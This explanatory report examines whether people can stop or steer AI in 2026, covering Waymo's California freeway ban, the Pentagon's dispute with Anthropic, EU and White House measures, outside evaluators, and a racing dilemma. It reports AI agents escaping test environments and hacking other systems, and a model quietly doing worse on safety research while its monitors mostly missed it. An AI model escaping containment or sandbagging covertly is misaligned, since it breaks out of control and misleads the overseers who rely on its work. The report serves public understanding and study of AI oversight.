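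Smith's own writing best supports the view that people could stop AI but won't. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he blames "brute economic forces" for taking humans out of the loop, but those forces act only through people who decide that keeping a human involved costs too much. He expects human involvement to become uneconomical in fields where data is plentiful, someone can verify the results, and nothing physical slows the work. Programming meets all three conditions, while running a hospital ward meets hardly any. These conditions are the closest he comes to explaining what remains for people under the word "mostly".

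Smith expects people to eventually lose the ability to stop AI. In the same post, he writes that AI will probably become smart enough to get around any physical safeguards. But he expects this to happen only after AI has gained far more control of the physical world than it had in 2026, so for now stopping it depends mainly on whether people are willing to.

It also matters which humans "our hands" refers to. One reader of that post worried about the people running AI, especially in authoritarian countries, where an elite might see everyone else as a burden. Another feared that the head of an AI company could use a widely deployed AI to seize power. In both cases, a few humans would still control the future, but that wouldn't reassure everyone else.

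### Waymo and the freeways

California's restriction of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, is a clear case of people stopping an AI. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

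That was six days after the first of the two incidents. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). No one had been hurt. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis still use city streets and that the company continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

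The department could act quickly because driverless taxis need a permit, so it didn't have to prove that the cars would injure somebody. Before the cars return, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for their return. Waymo had a strong reason to obey because the same permit covers its driving on city streets. Most AI agents in 2026 needed no comparable permit. They are also harder to watch, because a passer-by who could film a taxi overtaking the police can't see a program making poor decisions about loans.

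People had less success redirecting the cars than stopping them. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. California could take the cars off the freeway in less than a week, but Waymo's engineers still couldn't get them to recognise every closed lane after six months of trying.

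The ban may also put passengers in more danger if they go back to ordinary cars on freeways. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. But that figure probably comes mostly from other roads, because Waymo only began to offer freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and then paused them for part of 2026. It is also weak evidence about the risk to a road crew working behind cones.

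### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) also showed that it could get rid of an AI it didn't want. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI chooses and attacks targets by itself. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which ended in early September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology.

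Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic received two letters, each based on a different law. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government also told defence contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin called the record the government submitted to justify this "slim". She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

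The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue lets an agency exclude a product if someone might sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage", referred to deceptive acts and not to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

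The full court may reverse the ruling. Anthropic asked it on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because they have reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

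The two sides were fighting over which people should control Claude, and nothing in the dispute suggests that people couldn't. Hegseth's department feared that a supplier might disable its software during an operation, and there is a fair democratic argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide what the armed forces may do. But while California used its authority to limit AI, the Pentagon used its authority against a company that wanted to keep two limits in place. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. If she is right, the case will give officials more control over AI companies and result in fewer restrictions on AI.

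### Powers still waiting for a test

The European Commission has the strongest new powers. Since 2 August 2026, binding law has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

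A fine alone may not deter a company much. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million. If releasing a model three months early brought in an extra €1 billion of profit, the company would still gain €400 million after paying the maximum fine. Losing access to the European market would hurt more. If a quarter of the company's sales were in Europe, it could lose €5 billion in sales a year. But the Commission can't stop the same model from running elsewhere.

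The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing a 4 December Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after AI agents at both companies got out of test environments. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think the Commission lacks the power to act because the law exempts research. If they are right, Europe's rules apply only once a company sells a model, which may be too late for risks that arise during testing.

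The American measures are voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", whether or not it exceeds human ability, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

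The companies promised to meet these deadlines, but missing them isn't illegal. The Pentagon dispute suggests disappointing this administration can still hurt a company's business. That may make the companies keep their promises, but it also means the pressure depends on what officials happen to want.

Outside assessors have also started working inside the two companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Neither company can veto what the assessors publish, but both can remove some confidential material, and OpenAI can ask for a delay.

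The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business or close it. METR can only report what it saw, and even that is limited by redactions, which were heavy in its November report on Anthropic. Its reports are still useful, because a government can't respond to dangers it doesn't know about, and outsiders knew much less about what happened inside the companies before these arrangements.

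| Measure | Does it bind the companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over AI models | Yes, by law | Formal investigations planned |
| White House Accord | No | First deadline on 31 December |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Only as far as the company agreed | Under way |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Only as far as the company agreed | Under way |

### When AI did something else

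OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that the agents that interest the Commission got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. This was a serious failure, because companies use such environments to find out what an agent will do before it can affect anyone else. But it doesn't show that people couldn't shut the agents down, since an agent can enter a system without permission and not be planning to resist its owners.

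Butterick (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Big AI to humanity*. He is a lawyer who represents people suing AI companies, so he has no reason to play down the companies' mistakes. He finds it plausible that AI will hack its way out of containment and says this is "already happening". But he is impatient with stories in which a rogue AI then designs a supervirus, because he thinks they express fear without pointing to any realistic policy change.

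On 4 November, OpenAI reported a less dramatic failure that may matter more for people's ability to steer AI. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), it gave GPT-6 Astra matched sets of coding tasks, describing some as AI safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version, and it did not tell anyone that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

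Out of 1,000 items, that would mean 160 completed in one case and 100 in the other. A manager who saw only the 100 could easily conclude that safety problems are just hard. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. In Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts the model had about the work, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, so the result isn't evidence of an AI trying to gain power. But Smith finds disobedient AI somewhat reassuring because it warns people early, and a model that quietly does less gives no warning. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which the company measured by comparing matched tasks. AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research, including research on how to control later models.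 If the AI does that research badly, people may still be able to turn a model off but not know when they need to.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a more hopeful account of who is in charge. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, was published on 10 November to announce STABL, a new non-profit research organisation. They think debates about AI confuse whether AI could transform society with whether anything outside the laboratory will slow that transformation. They write that many heads of AI companies expect little to slow it, and predict, for example, a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

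Narayanan and Kapoor had already called AI a "normal" technology in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the term for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. A factory owner in 1900 could buy an electric motor, but had to rearrange the factory before the motor made much difference.

Good evidence from 2026 supports this view. Programmers who used AI produced far more code but released only a little more software, because people still had to test and approve it. California officials also issued an order to Waymo that slowed down a technology its owner considered ready.

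But controlling how fast decisions pass to AI does not by itself change where the process leads. If an organisation hands 5% of its remaining decisions to AI every year, people still make 36% of the original decisions after 20 years. At 20% a year, they make about 1%. The slower organisation is much better off, and its people have had two decades to notice what is happening and change course. If they never do, they will also lose nearly all of their say, only later. This slower process is called gradual disempowerment.

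Kapoor and colleagues say that the institutions need serious reform, and that alignment, the effort to make an AI's behaviour match what people intend, is only one defence among many. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central. Resilience is useful even if AI turns out to be hard to steer. A hospital that can run for a week without its software is safer whether the software fails because of a bug, a criminal or an AI that no longer follows instructions.

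The weakness in their account is that organisations can quickly remove a bottleneck when it costs them money. The software company that told its staff to double their output cut back on human review within about a year because its reviewers couldn't keep up.

### Why restraint is hard to agree on

Smith's "brute economic forces" work in the same way between companies. Suppose two AI companies can each hold back on a risky project or press on with it. The numbers show how well one of them does, and the other faces the same choice:

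| | Its rival holds back | Its rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The company presses on | 5 | 1 |

Each company does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival presses on. Both companies therefore press on, even if neither is reckless or wrong about the danger. They get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

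If a company were fined more than 2 for pressing on, holding back would be its better choice in both columns. A reliable agreement between the two companies could have the same effect. Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so they have more chance to build trust than in the table, but each would need to see what the other was doing.

In the United States, such an agreement could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could hold talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI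 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are very different from a secret deal, and the subscribers may well lose. But the lawsuit could still lead a cautious company lawyer to advise against even discussing a pause with a rival.

The subscribers have a point. Companies that agree to slow down could also be protecting their prices, and customers would find it hard to tell the difference. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Altman is also right that a company can do a lot alone, such as testing its models more thoroughly. But a company that delays a release by six months on its own bears the whole loss itself, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

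Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting a limit itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal. A US law would not bind companies in China, so governments would have to agree on limits and check that they were all keeping to them. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide, but an inspector outside it can't tell whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.
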